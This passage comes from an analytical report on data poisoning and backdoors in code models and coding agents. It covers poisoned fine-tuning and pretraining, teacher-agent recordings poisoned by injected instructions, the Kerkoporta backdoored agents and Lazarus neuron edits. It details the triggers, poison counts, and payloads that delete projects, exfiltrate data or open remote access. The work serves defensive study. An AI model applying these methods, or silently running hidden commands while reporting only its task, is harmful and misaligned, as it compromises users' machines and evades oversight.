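Fixed triggers were the easiest to learn. Generated comments were the hardest and also caused the most false triggers, probably because text that suits its surroundings is more likely to resemble something in a clean file. Longer triggers worked better. At a 0.05% poison rate, adding six to ten words to the fixed line instead of one to five raised CodeT5+'s average success rate from 2.4% to 29.6%. Wang and colleagues tested only continuous pieces of text, so these results may not hold for triggers based on coding style.

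Batch size had a larger effect than any of these. A batch is the group of examples that the training program processes before each update to the weights. A poisoned example in a batch of one determines the whole update, but in a batch of 32 the program averages its influence with that of up to 31 clean examples. At a 0.1% poison rate, average success fell from over 80% with a batch of one to under 5% with a batch of 32. Part of this drop may reflect generally weaker training, because the models also wrote worse summaries at larger batch sizes, and PLBART's were nearly useless. Still, the table's results all come from a batch size of one, the most favourable setting for an attacker.

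Repeated passes through the data strengthened the backdoor only up to a point. With five poisoned functions in 10,000, CodeT5 and PLBART barely learned the backdoor in the first three passes. CodeT5+ reached more than 90% with the fixed trigger by the fourth pass, then fell to about 25% by the tenth, perhaps because it had memorised the five functions instead of learning to recognise the trigger in new ones. A developer who trains for longer could therefore strengthen or weaken a backdoor without knowing it exists.

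Code summarisation is easier to backdoor than code generation. The summarisation payload was the same sentence every time, while a vulnerability has to fit the variable names, libraries and purpose of the program around it. The harm is also less direct, since a false summary matters only if it persuades a reviewer to accept bad code.

### Turning a poison rate into a count

Lee and colleagues come closer to code generation with a repair task, in which the model receives a faulty Java function and writes a corrected one. Their payload was a fixed patch containing an infinite loop, and they counted a success only if the output matched it exactly. The training set contained 46,680 examples, so a poison rate of 0.2% gives

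$$46{,}680 \times 0.002 = 93.36$$

or 93 poisoned examples after rounding down. The same rate would mean 20 examples in a dataset of 10,000 and 2,000 in a dataset of a million.

The researchers tested whether an attacker could succeed with fewer examples by choosing them well. Their method briefly trains a scoring model, masks the trigger in each example, and keeps the examples where masking most changes the model's support for the payload. The table shows the range of average success rates across five kinds of trigger for CodeBERT, another small code model.

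| Poison rate | Poisoned examples | Chosen at random | Chosen by score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.20% | 93 | 48–73% | 61–88% |
| 0.25% | 116 | 80–98% | 85–99% |
| 0.30% | 140 | 87–98% | 90–99.8% |

Careful selection improved the average in every case, and at the lowest rate it usually made results more consistent between runs. But for all five triggers, 116 random examples did better than 93 carefully chosen ones, so selection helped less than adding 23 examples. Selection is useful to an attacker who can't place more examples, but it doesn't reduce the number needed from about a hundred to a handful.

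The same study shows that a high success rate can be misleading. The model's task was to judge whether code is defective, and the attacker wanted it to call defective code safe. With 21 well-chosen poisoned examples among 21,854, it did so 70.7% of the time for one trigger. A clean model made the same mistake on 56.7% of the triggered files, so the backdoor added only 14 percentage points. When the poisoned examples were chosen at random, it added about four.

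### Poisoning an agent's practice sessions

Coding agents learn from recorded sessions of another agent or a person reading, deciding and acting. Boisvert and colleagues studied backdoors in agents trained this way to use customer-service tools or browse the web. The payload was a tool call that sent the user's private information to the attacker, much like the harmful commands a coding agent might run. They considered an attacker who contributes poisoned sessions, one who releases a backdoored model, and one who tampers with the environment where the developer records new sessions.

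An attacker who contributes sessions needed only a small number of poisoned ones, and the success rate rose sharply near that number. The researchers added poisoned customer-service sessions to about 4,000 clean ones. Adding 40 had no effect and 80 produced the payload in 1% of tests, but 100 produced it in 97%. The web agents' dataset had about 45,000 examples, each a single step rather than a whole session. The payload first appeared with 225 poisoned examples, and 454 raised the success rate to 99.1%. The researchers also kept the clean original of each poisoned web example, so the model trained on closely matched clean and poisoned versions.

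Success rates also rose suddenly in experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues, likely because a model tends to choose its most probable output. The payload's probability can grow steadily during training without any visible effect until it overtakes that of the normal answer, and then the success rate jumps. An attacker who doesn't know this threshold may fail by using slightly too little poisoned data, but doubling the amount can be enough to make the attack work.

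To simulate an attacker who releases a backdoored model, Boisvert and colleagues poisoned half of the customer-service data, as Syros and colleagues did with the data for their coding agents. After further fine-tuning on up to 5,000 clean examples, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Tampering with the environment is the most original of the three attacks, and it requires no access to the training data. Developers often save money by recording a strong "teacher" agent as it attempts many tasks, then fine-tuning a cheaper "student" on the recordings. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or tool output that the teacher will read. If the teacher obeys, the recording shows an agent reading a piece of text and then taking a harmful action, and the student learns to do the same.

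In the customer-service test, the researchers arranged for 200 of 4,000 recordings to contain a successful attack. Fine-tuning raised the student's rate of harmful actions from 17% to 100%. In the web test, 1,242 of 54,000 examples were poisoned, and the rate rose from 41% to 91.7%. Those web recordings had first passed two rounds of checks in which language models assigned each one a goal and judged its quality. The students also got better at their ordinary tasks, so a developer looking at performance would think the training had succeeded.

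The trigger in these students was the injected instruction itself, which already worked on some clean models, so this was not a pure backdoor. The attack made an existing weakness far more reliable and a lasting part of the student's weights. The researchers did not test whether an innocuous phrase placed beside the instructions would later work on its own. They also set the share of compromised recordings themselves, so the experiment does not show how many pages or tools a real attacker would have to control.

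For coding agents, the equivalent would be a repository or package with misleading documentation that a teacher model reads during practice. This could be an easier way to get malicious examples into fine-tuning data than persuading a developer to accept finished ones. But the attack works only if the teacher follows the documentation, and a developer can discard recordings that contain unexpected network requests or commands.

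### From small models to current assistants

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than current coding assistants, but larger models are not necessarily safer. Boisvert and colleagues repeated the customer-service attack on four sizes of one model family, using 200 poisoned sessions for each. The 3-billion-parameter model produced the payload 47.0% of the time, while the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models did so 99.7% of the time. Greater capability seems to have helped the larger models learn the attacker's rule. The largest commercial models are well beyond this range, and one model family is too little evidence to predict how many poisoned examples an attack on them would need.

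Differences in training are a better reason for doubt. Most of these studies fine-tuned a model for one task, so every poisoned example bore directly on the behaviour they tested. The developer of a general assistant mixes many tasks and may use large batches, and large batches weakened the attack on summarisation. Some of the extra data could still help the attacker by supplying clean look-alikes, as in Clarke and colleagues' experiments. Nobody can work out the net effect of these differences from the poison rate alone.

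Many of the payloads were also simpler than a useful attack on a coding assistant would require. A fixed sentence, patch or tool call is easy for a model to learn and for researchers to count. A fixed tool call is still realistic for an agent, since one harmful command can work in many projects. Vulnerable code is harder because it has to fit each program. The closest test, by Aghakhani and colleagues, had much lower success rates than the attacks with fixed outputs, but it used a model from several years ago, and a model that is better at programming might adapt the payload more successfully.

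Finally, fine-tuning is often not the last stage of training. Boisvert and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives subsequent reinforcement learning. They argue that rewarding task completion would probably leave it in place, because the agent still completes its tasks. That is plausible if the reward doesn't depend on how the agent completes them.

The findings apply most directly to a company that fine-tunes an open model with 7 to 32 billion parameters on a few thousand agent sessions, some of them from outside sources. A hundred poisoned sessions could be enough to plant a trigger, and the standard data-cleaning method that Wang and colleagues tried caught none of the poisoned examples in their smallest attacks. The largest assistants learn in the same way, but an attacker would have to get poisoned examples past a private data selection process and guess how many the training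 run requires.

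## Planting a trigger through pretraining data

An outsider can add poisoned documents to pretraining data much more easily than to fine-tuning data, but pretraining datasets are far larger, so the same number of poisoned documents makes up a far smaller share. How much protection this gives depends on whether an attacker needs to poison a certain share of the data or just a certain number of documents.

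### How 250 documents planted a simple backdoor

The best-known evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, published in October 2025 by Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions. They pretrained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of text was about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much as the smallest. Some of the smaller models were trained on half or twice the standard amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's data.

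The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity (unpredictability) of the model's output with and without the trigger, and treated an increase of more than 50 as a noticeable breakdown. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase was over 200 at every model size.

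The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If attackers needed to poison a fixed share of the data, the largest model would have taken more than 20 times as many documents as the smallest. If they need only a fixed number of documents, their effort stays the same as developers collect more text, and a larger corpus gives them more places to plant those documents.

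Gibberish is about the easiest payload to teach, since any random output will do, but it is of little use against a programmer, who would notice it at once. Souly and colleagues therefore tried a more specific payload, in which the model switches from English to German after the trigger. They continued training a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters, poisoning between 0.1% and 5% of the data, and found that success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They left open whether teaching an agent to take harmful actions would need more poisoned data, and whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive realistic post-training.

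### From gibberish to a harmful command

Hu and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, studied both questions in October 2026. They pretrained three Qwen3-design models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text each. They then trained each one on clean data to act as an agent that answers requests with shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The model has to memorise only one fixed line, and the attacker can change what runs on the victim's machine at any time by rewriting the script.

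The researchers tested both kinds of trigger introduced earlier. The rare string was a run of unusual characters that they put in a support ticket, chat message or log excerpt attached to an unrelated task. The ordinary string was any folder path containing "anthropic", which appeared in the user's own request. After fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter model responded to paths it had never seen about as often as to those in the poisoned data (92.0% and 92.2%). It had learned the general pattern, so an attacker would not have to guess a company's exact folder names.

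The researchers also compared two ways of writing the poison. The first demonstrates the behaviour through invented conversations in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. Zhang, Rando and colleagues had used this design in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). The second states the behaviour as a fact, in documents that look like ordinary technical writing and mention that the trigger calls for the command. Hu and colleagues had a language model write these documents on many topics and in many styles, so that they had little in common besides the rule.

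Stating the rule worked much better than demonstrating it. In the largest model, demonstrations achieved a final Pass@32 of 3.2% with the ordinary string and 0.0% with the rare one, while statements achieved 92.7% and 10.5%. The researchers suggest that a conversation teaches a way of replying, which later chat training can overwrite, whereas a statement teaches a belief that later training never contradicts. That is plausible, but the statements came in 50 styles and the demonstrations in only 20, so greater variety may explain part of the gap.

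The next table gives the results for stated poison at 0.1% of tokens, after all post-training. Each figure is the average of three models trained with different random seeds, followed by the lowest and highest.

| Trigger | Parameters | Pass@32 | Success in a single run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary string | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) |
| Ordinary string | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) |
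| Ordinary string | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |

Average success rose with model size for both triggers. The increase from the smallest model to the largest is clear for the ordinary string and less certain for the rare one. Success also depended heavily on chance. Among the three 1.7-billion-parameter models with the ordinary string, Pass@32 ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%, so an attacker with only one attempt to poison a company's next model could not have predicted the result.

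### What Pass@32 does to the headline figure

The headline figure of 92.7% allows 32 attempts at each prompt. In a single run, the ordinary string worked about half the time and the rare string less than 2% of the time. The single-run figures are the right ones for an attacker who expects only one chance, such as when an agent reads a planted web page once.

For an attacker whose trigger turns up in many different tasks, Pass@32 can actually be too low, because it repeats the same prompt 32 times. The best of the three large models with the rare string produced the command in 3.96% of single runs. If 32 different tasks each contained the trigger, and they resembled the test prompts, the chance of at least one success would be

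$$1 - (1 - 0.0396)^{32} \approx 73\%$$

The same model's Pass@32 was only 20.0%. On a minority of prompts, the command appeared in about one run in five, and repeating the other prompts never produced it. A rare string in a popular web page could therefore do more damage than the headline figure suggests, while the same string in one obscure file would probably do none.

### How good the controls were

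Routine testing would not have revealed the backdoor. Models trained without poison never produced the command, and the poisoned models did not produce it on 300 ordinary shell requests either. When the researchers removed the rare string from the test prompts, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of runs. They also performed about as well as clean models. At 4 billion parameters, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, and the clean one averaged 58.3%.

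These controls leave little doubt that the poison caused the behaviour, but they are less informative about the ordinary string. The test prompts for that string asked the model to set up software, and at least some asked for a remote setup script, so downloading and running a script was a natural response. For the rare string, the researchers deliberately excluded tasks about downloading or installing. The gap between 92.7% and 10.5% therefore reflects the kind of task as well as the kind of trigger.

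Neither control for the poisoned models used setup requests with another company's name in the path. Such requests would show how specific the backdoor is to its target, which matters to an attacker who wants to harm one company without alerting everyone else.

### Surviving clean post-training

The backdoor was mostly dormant when pretraining ended. In the 4-billion-parameter models with the ordinary string, average Pass@32 was 30.2% at that point, and in one of the three it was just 1.3%. It then changed as follows:

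| Stage completed | Ordinary string | Rare string |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pretraining | 30.2% | 0.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 92.0% | 13.1% |
| Preference training | 91.3% | 13.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Hu and colleagues explain the jump by noting that a freshly pretrained model hasn't yet learned the format of requests. Clean fine-tuning taught it to act as an agent, which also enabled it to issue the attacker's command along with the other commands it knew. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could have concluded that it was safe.

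The fine-tuning was substantial, with five passes through about 144,000 examples, nearly half of them about terminal use. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones, used 9,369 pairs of safe and unsafe replies. The reinforcement learning was a much milder test, covering 200 tasks, each answered in one turn. It took about 36 hours of processor time on the largest model, compared with roughly 1,730 for pretraining. A commercial agent may be trained on far more and far longer tasks, so the results are only weak evidence that a backdoor would survive its reinforcement learning.

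In earlier experiments, only some backdoors survived further training. Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus and trained models with up to 7 billion parameters. A backdoor that made the model write gibberish and another that made it repeat its confidential instructions both survived fine-tuning and preference training. The gibberish backdoor survived even when poison made up 0.001% of the data. A third backdoor, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not measurably survive. When Souly and colleagues trained their German-switching model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, the backdoor almost vanished.

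Most of these results fit the explanation that clean training removes a backdoor when it teaches the opposite of the payload, and otherwise tends to leave the backdoor in place. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and the German questions taught the model to stay in English. But safety training doesn't teach a model to stop writing gibberish after a strange string, and Hu and colleagues used no training data aimed at stopping their agents from running downloaded scripts.

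Two things complicate this explanation. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models may have been too weak to learn the harmful-request backdoor properly. And in a fine-tuning experiment by Souly and colleagues, about 100,000 clean examples with no harmful requests erased a similar backdoor when all the poisoned examples came first. Still, the explanation suggests a useful experiment, which none of these researchers ran. A developer who doesn't know the trigger could train an agent to refuse unverified downloads in general, then test whether this removes a backdoor with that payload.

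### Share or number?

The main result of Hu and colleagues came from poisoning 0.1% of the tokens. What that implies for a commercial model, whose corpus might contain 15 trillion tokens, depends on whether the share or the number has to stay the same. If it is the share, the attacker needs 150 times the 100 million poisoned tokens used in the experiment:

$$0.001 \times 15 \text{ trillion} = 15 \text{ billion tokens}$$

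The poisoned documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 100 million tokens is about 500,000 documents and 15 billion tokens is about 75 million, or nearly 4% of the pages in a typical Common Crawl release. At the survival rates given earlier, an attacker relying on comments would need about 7.5 billion posts for the larger figure, instead of 50 million for the smaller one. If only the number of poisoned documents matters, and not their share of the corpus, the original 500,000 would still be enough, at 0.00067% of the corpus. That would be a big operation, but an attacker could manage it with a language model and a set of cheap websites, provided the pages reached the corpus.

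Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents, while Hu and colleagues had no successes with 250 at any model size they tried. But Hu and colleagues used shorter documents. Those of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them are more fairly compared with 2,500 of the shorter ones, which total about 500,000 tokens. With that amount, gibberish worked reliably, while the harmful command appeared on 1.4% of prompts in one 4-billion-parameter model and almost never in the smaller ones. Teaching a model to write a specific command, and to keep doing so after post-training, evidently takes much more poisoned data than teaching it to produce gibberish.

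Hu and colleagues tested several smaller doses, each only once. The next table shows the runs most useful for comparing share with number. All used the rare string, and the last row shows one of the three large models from the main experiment.

| Parameters | Corpus (tokens) | Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | Final Pass@32 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
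| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |

Neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share of the data explains these results. If the number alone decided the outcome, the first three rows would be similar. If the share did, the first row would have the highest success of those three. Model size could explain why the smallest model did badly, but not why the largest did. The 1.7-billion-parameter model also did better here than any of the three models in the main experiment, even though their data contained ten times as many poisoned documents and four times the share. Results vary too much between runs for single results to show which explanation is right.

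They also make the widely quoted lower limit look unreliable. The 1.4% at a poison rate of 0.0005% is 14 of 1,000 prompts, and about 22 of 32,000 individual runs. The effect is probably real, because the same model never produced the command on those tasks without the trigger. But it is too weak for an attacker to rely on, and twenty times as much poison gave a lower result. For the more dangerous ordinary string, Hu and colleagues tested the largest model only with the full dose and with 250 documents, and the 250 documents had no effect. The amount of poison needed could lie anywhere in the 2,000-fold range between those two doses.

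The evidence for a fixed number of poisoned examples is stronger in fine-tuning, where experiments take little enough compute to repeat. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's public service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, and 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave success rates above 80% whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested a payload more relevant to this report. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter agent to upload the user's credentials once the date in its instructions reached a chosen year, and varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 runs.

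The model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and it usually did from 1,000 or more. Results showed no steady trend with the poisoned share of the data. Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%. However, Pallakonda and colleagues varied the clean data only from 795 to 3,181 examples, so their results are weak evidence about a corpus of trillions of tokens. In the code-summarisation experiments described earlier, a large enough clean dataset made 20 poisoned examples ineffective.

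Larger models learned more from the same poison in the main experiment by Hu and colleagues, which kept the corpus at 100 billion tokens. In practice, developers also give larger models more data, which dilutes the poison. When Souly and colleagues increased the data with model size, the attack's success stayed about the same, perhaps because the larger models' better learning made up for the dilution.

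Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger models keeping less of the bias from planted comments. After clean fine-tuning, their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the bias, while those with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. Comments in plain prose, without question-and-answer labels, left no bias in the largest model. Their poison had no trigger and reused 40 short passages for each pair of rival companies, whereas Hu and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of different documents. Either difference could explain the disagreement, but the disagreement is still a good reason not to extrapolate the rising trend from 4 billion parameters to models hundreds of times larger.

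The number of poisoned documents probably predicts whether a backdoor takes hold better than their share of the corpus does, at least for simple payloads, so a large corpus is a poor defence. Nobody knows how many documents it takes to plant a harmful command that survives post-training, or whether that number stays constant as the corpus grows. Finding out would require training the same model several times on corpora of different sizes, with the same poisoned documents in each.

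### Poison that leaves out the payload

All the attacks described so far put the payload in the training data, where a developer could in principle search for it. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) showed in *Winter Soldier*, later presented at ICLR 2026, that the payload doesn't have to be there. They chose a secret prompt and response, calculated how training on that pair would change a model's weights, and searched for other text that would move the weights in a similar direction. Models trained on this text learned to give the secret response to the secret prompt, although neither appeared in their data and the poisoned text made up less than 0.005% of tokens.

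Bouaziz and colleagues designed their method to let dataset owners detect whether someone had trained on their data, and it is far from a practical attack on a coding model. The response was a string of at most ten random tokens, and the researchers checked whether each token was among the model's 20 most likely predictions, which is much easier than getting the model to write a working command. They tested models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and no post-training. The attacker also has to know the target's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The poisoned text reads as nonsense, and a standard quality classifier rated every sample as low quality. Their work shows that searching for known payloads can't guarantee a clean corpus, but ordinary quality filters would stop the attack in its present form.

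### From a fixed command to vulnerable code

Hu and colleagues state that their payload was a fixed string. They did not try to plant commands that adapt to the computer they run on, triggers that depend on a combination of conditions, or a tendency to insert subtle vulnerabilities fitted to each codebase. They find the last possibility particularly worrying, but the fine-tuning experiments suggest that such vulnerabilities would be harder to plant than a fixed command.

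Their agents were also simple by current standards. After all the training, the large poisoned models gave exactly the expected command on only 11.5% of ordinary test requests. Each attack test was a single reply, counted as a success if it contained the command. A language model that checked a sample of those commands judged that 98.5% of those produced with the ordinary string, and 93.7% with the rare one, would have downloaded and run the script. But a commercial agent works through many steps, receives the results of its actions, and may run in a harness that blocks such a command.

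The experiments also left out midtraining, the extra round of training on selected data, which could weaken or strengthen a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly weakened their German-switching backdoor, which suggests that clean midtraining would help the developer. But if some poisoned documents passed the selection, they would appear later in training and make up a larger share of the data.

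The largest model tested had 4 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, because the attack's success was still rising with model size at that size. Larger models might remember a rare rule better, but they might also be better at recognising that a request to list files gives no reason to download and run a stranger's script. Experiments on models of up to 4 billion parameters can't show which effect would be stronger in frontier models.

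## Backdoored model files for coding agents

An attacker who publishes a finished model can test the backdoor and retrain until it works before releasing the file. They don't have to get poisoned data past anyone's filters or guess how much of it a training run needs. The remaining difficulty is getting someone to run the model. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes backdoored model files and poisoned datasets as ways to run an attacker's code through a coding agent.

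The file can be a complete checkpoint or an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a user loads on top of a well-known model. Adapters come from LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains only the added weights. An attacker can publish the adapter by itself, or merge it into the model and publish the result as an ordinary checkpoint.

### Why a tool call is worse than bad text

When a chat model suggests a harmful command, the user still has to copy it and run it. Vulnerable code takes even more steps to cause harm. A developer has to accept it, reviewers have to miss the flaw, the program has to go into use, and the attacker then has to find and exploit the flaw.

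A malicious tool call skips all of these steps if the user lets the agent run commands without asking. The harness executes it like any other call, and the model can carry on with its task. In an example from Syros and colleagues, a user asks an agent to find leftover to-do notes. The agent reads a file that contains the trigger, issues the attacker's command alongside the search, and mentions only the search in its final reply.

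Tool calls also make a backdoor more portable. Older agents wrote their actions as plain text in a format specific to one program, so a backdoor learned in that format was of little use elsewhere. Current harnesses describe their tools in a structured form that many models can use, which lets users swap models but also lets one malicious model work in several harnesses. An attacker can find out what even a proprietary harness requires by connecting it to a model on their own computer and reading everything it sends.

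### Kerkoporta: training a backdoor into a reasoning agent

Syros and colleagues, at Northeastern University and Microsoft, applied their method, Kerkoporta, to two open models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, which are small enough to run on ordinary hardware. They tried three payloads. One deletes the project's files, one sends the attacker every command the user types from then on, and one lets the attacker connect to the user's machine. Deleting the files ends the agent's task, but the other two payloads let the agent finish it.

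The researchers first recorded a larger Qwen model solving about 2,400 coding tasks in Claude Code. To make a poisoned session, they put the trigger in something the agent reads, such as a list of files, and the payload in the agent's next step. They also added a matching session without either, so the two differed only in the trigger and the payload that followed it. Clarke and colleagues strengthened their triggers with this kind of contrast.

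Because of these matching sessions, the stated poison rates of 50%, 25% and 10% come to 25%, 16.7% and 8.3% of everything the model trained on.

The researchers ran the main test on five open-source repositories not used in training. They gave the agent a harmless task in each, such as summarising the project, and placed the trigger in a file's name or contents. The table shows how often the payload ran and had its intended effect, averaged over the five repositories.

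| Payload | 4B, 25% rate | 4B, 50% rate | 9B, 25% rate | 9B, 50% rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Delete the project | 63.4% | 84.4% | 49.2% | 94.0% |
| Report the user's commands | 32.7% | 94.8% | 58.4% | 84.1% |
| Open a remote connection | 44.3% | 89.7% | 57.9% | 89.0% |

The attack never worked on these repositories at rates of 10% and below, which the researchers tried only with the command-reporting payload. It sometimes worked at those rates on unused tasks from the training collection, and at the two higher rates it worked on 85.9% to 100% of them. An attacker who tested the model only on familiar tasks would therefore greatly overestimate how well the attack works on these repositories. Results at the 25% rate also varied widely between repositories. The 4B model produced each of the three payloads at least 90% of the time in one repository and never produced any of them in another.

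These success rates count only runs in which the agent encountered the trigger. With the 4B model and the command-reporting payload at the 50% rate, the agent encountered the trigger in 90 of 100 runs, and the payload took effect in 85. The table shows 94.8% rather than 85% because it excludes the ten runs without the trigger and gives each repository equal weight.

Kerkoporta needed much more poisoned data than the customer-service agents of Boisvert and colleagues, which learned their backdoor from 100 sessions. Even a stated rate of 10% amounts to 240 sessions. Kerkoporta's move to unfamiliar projects probably explains much of the difference, since Boisvert and colleagues tested their agents on the kind of task they had trained them for. Syros and colleagues kept the clean data fixed while adding poisoned sessions, so their results can't show whether the number or the share of poisoned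 sessions mattered.

The need for a 50% poison rate is a weak objection to this attack, because an attacker who owns the training set only has to generate another 1,200 sessions automatically.

### False triggers and visible reasoning

The backdoored models almost never produced the payload without the trigger. The false-trigger rate was zero in 11 of the 12 combinations in the table. The exception was the 9B model with the remote-connection payload at the 50% rate, which misfired in 5 of 20 runs in one repository, for an overall false-trigger rate of 5%.

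Each of these rates comes from only 100 trigger-free runs. A model with a true misfire rate of 1% would still show no misfires in 100 runs about 37% of the time. At that rate, an agent with a payload that deletes projects would destroy about ten projects in a thousand ordinary tasks, and its users would soon complain.

The attack also depended on the model's visible reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before acting. In the poisoned sessions, the model noted in this text that it had seen the trigger and would carry out the payload. Removing these notes from the training data reduced the attack's success rate on unfamiliar repositories from 94.8% to 1.0% for the 4B model and from 84.1% to zero for the 9B model. The attack still succeeded on 60.9% of familiar tasks with the 9B model, so that model had learned some of the backdoor behavior but didn't apply it to unfamiliar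 repositories.

This is a weakness, because anyone reading the model's reasoning would see the attack described there. The weakness may not last. Syros and colleagues suggest larger models might learn the backdoor without such notes, and they cite other experiments in which a poisoned model's reasoning looked harmless. They did not test either possibility in an attack on coding agents.

### What the backdoor cost in ability

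Fine-tuning on the poisoned sessions made both models worse at programming, and few people will keep using a model that programs badly. The researchers then used a short round of reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks to restore the models' ability. The next table gives average scores on two coding benchmarks and the attack's success rate on the unfamiliar repositories.

| Model and stage | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success |
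|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4B, original | 31.0% | 42.9% | – |
| 4B, after poisoned fine-tuning | 24.1% | 38.1% | 94.8% |
| 4B, after 12 steps of reinforcement learning | 35.6% | 40.9% | 96.2% |
| 9B, original | 40.9% | 54.3% | – |
| 9B, after poisoned fine-tuning | 35.8% | 47.4% | 84.1% |
| 9B, after 22 steps of reinforcement learning | 36.5% | 47.3% | 83.8% |

Syros and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning recovers "most or all of this loss". That is fair for the 4B model, which ended above its original score on one benchmark and close to it on the other. But the 9B model finished 4.4 points below its original score on the first benchmark and 7.0 points below on the second, where reinforcement learning made no difference. It catches up only if we exclude runs that hit the time limit. The poisoned model timed out on SWE-bench twice as often as the original (92 runs against 46), and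 a user waiting for a bug fix would count those runs as failures.

The comparison is also weak evidence of how much the backdoor itself reduced performance. The original models did not get the extra reinforcement learning, which might have improved them too. The researchers used the same simple harness for that training and for the benchmarks, so part of the 4B model's gain may come from practice with the harness.

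The attack's success rate hardly changed during reinforcement learning, as Boisvert and colleagues had predicted for agents rewarded only for completing their tasks. But this training lasted only 12 steps, with eight tasks per step and eight attempts at each task, or 768 attempts in total. The researchers take the result as evidence that further training on good behaviour is a poor defence. It is good evidence that the backdoor survives brief further training by the attacker, but much weaker evidence that it would survive the long training a large developer might carry out.

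### Moving between harnesses

The researchers recorded all the poisoned sessions in Claude Code. In a separate comparison at the 50% rate, the backdoor worked in Claude Code 97.0% of the time for the 4B model and 91.0% for the 9B model. Without adaptation, it also worked in Pi, an open-source harness, at 74.0% and 77.0%, and in OpenAI's Codex CLI at 37.3% and 63.0%. The larger drop in Codex CLI is probably because it expects shell commands in a different form. In one of the five repositories, neither model's payload ever worked in Codex CLI.

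An attacker can also restrict the backdoor to one harness. The researchers trained versions to respond to the trigger only if the harness offered a particular tool found in Claude Code. With that tool available, the attack worked 62.8% of the time for the 4B model and 95.0% for the 9B model. It never worked when they removed the tool or ran the models in Pi. A company that tests a model in one harness and uses it in another could therefore miss the backdoor even if its testers happened to include the trigger.

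### Lazarus: editing a few neurons

*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker with access to the weights may not need to fine-tune the model. Their method, Lazarus, changes fewer than ten neurons.

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to a running list of numbers, or vector. At the end, the model turns this vector into a score for every possible next token. The last layer includes a block of thousands of neurons. Each neuron reads the incoming vector *h*, computes an activation *a*ₙ(*h*), and adds its own output vector *w*ₙ multiplied by that activation:

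$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} a_n(h)\,w_n$$

Little computation follows this block, so a neuron here can directly raise the score of a chosen token. Some of the neurons are dormant: switching them off barely changes the model's output on ordinary text. Zeng and colleagues rewrote a few of these so that each activates when the trigger is present, but not on ordinary text, and pushes the model towards one token of the payload. Each rewritten neuron also responds to the payload tokens already written, so the neurons activate in order and the model writes out the command. A payload of seven tokens takes about seven neurons.

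This is possible because the model already distinguishes text that contains the trigger from text that doesn't, and the edit adds a new response to that distinction. The researchers confirmed that the model makes this distinction with simple linear classifiers, which could often tell the two kinds of text apart using the vector entering the last block.

Zeng and colleagues also proved a limit on how much the edit needs to disturb normal behaviour. Let κ be the average change in the model's next-token predictions when the chosen neurons are switched off, measured as KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The average shift in next-token probabilities, measured as total variation distance, is then at most

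$$\sqrt{\kappa/2} + \varepsilon$$

where the attacker can make ε as small as desired. In two of the three models they studied, switching off 128 dormant neurons kept κ below 0.001, which gives a shift of at most about 2.2 percentage points. The proof covers only the ordinary inputs that the attacker took into account, and it assumes that a linear test can separate them from triggered ones.

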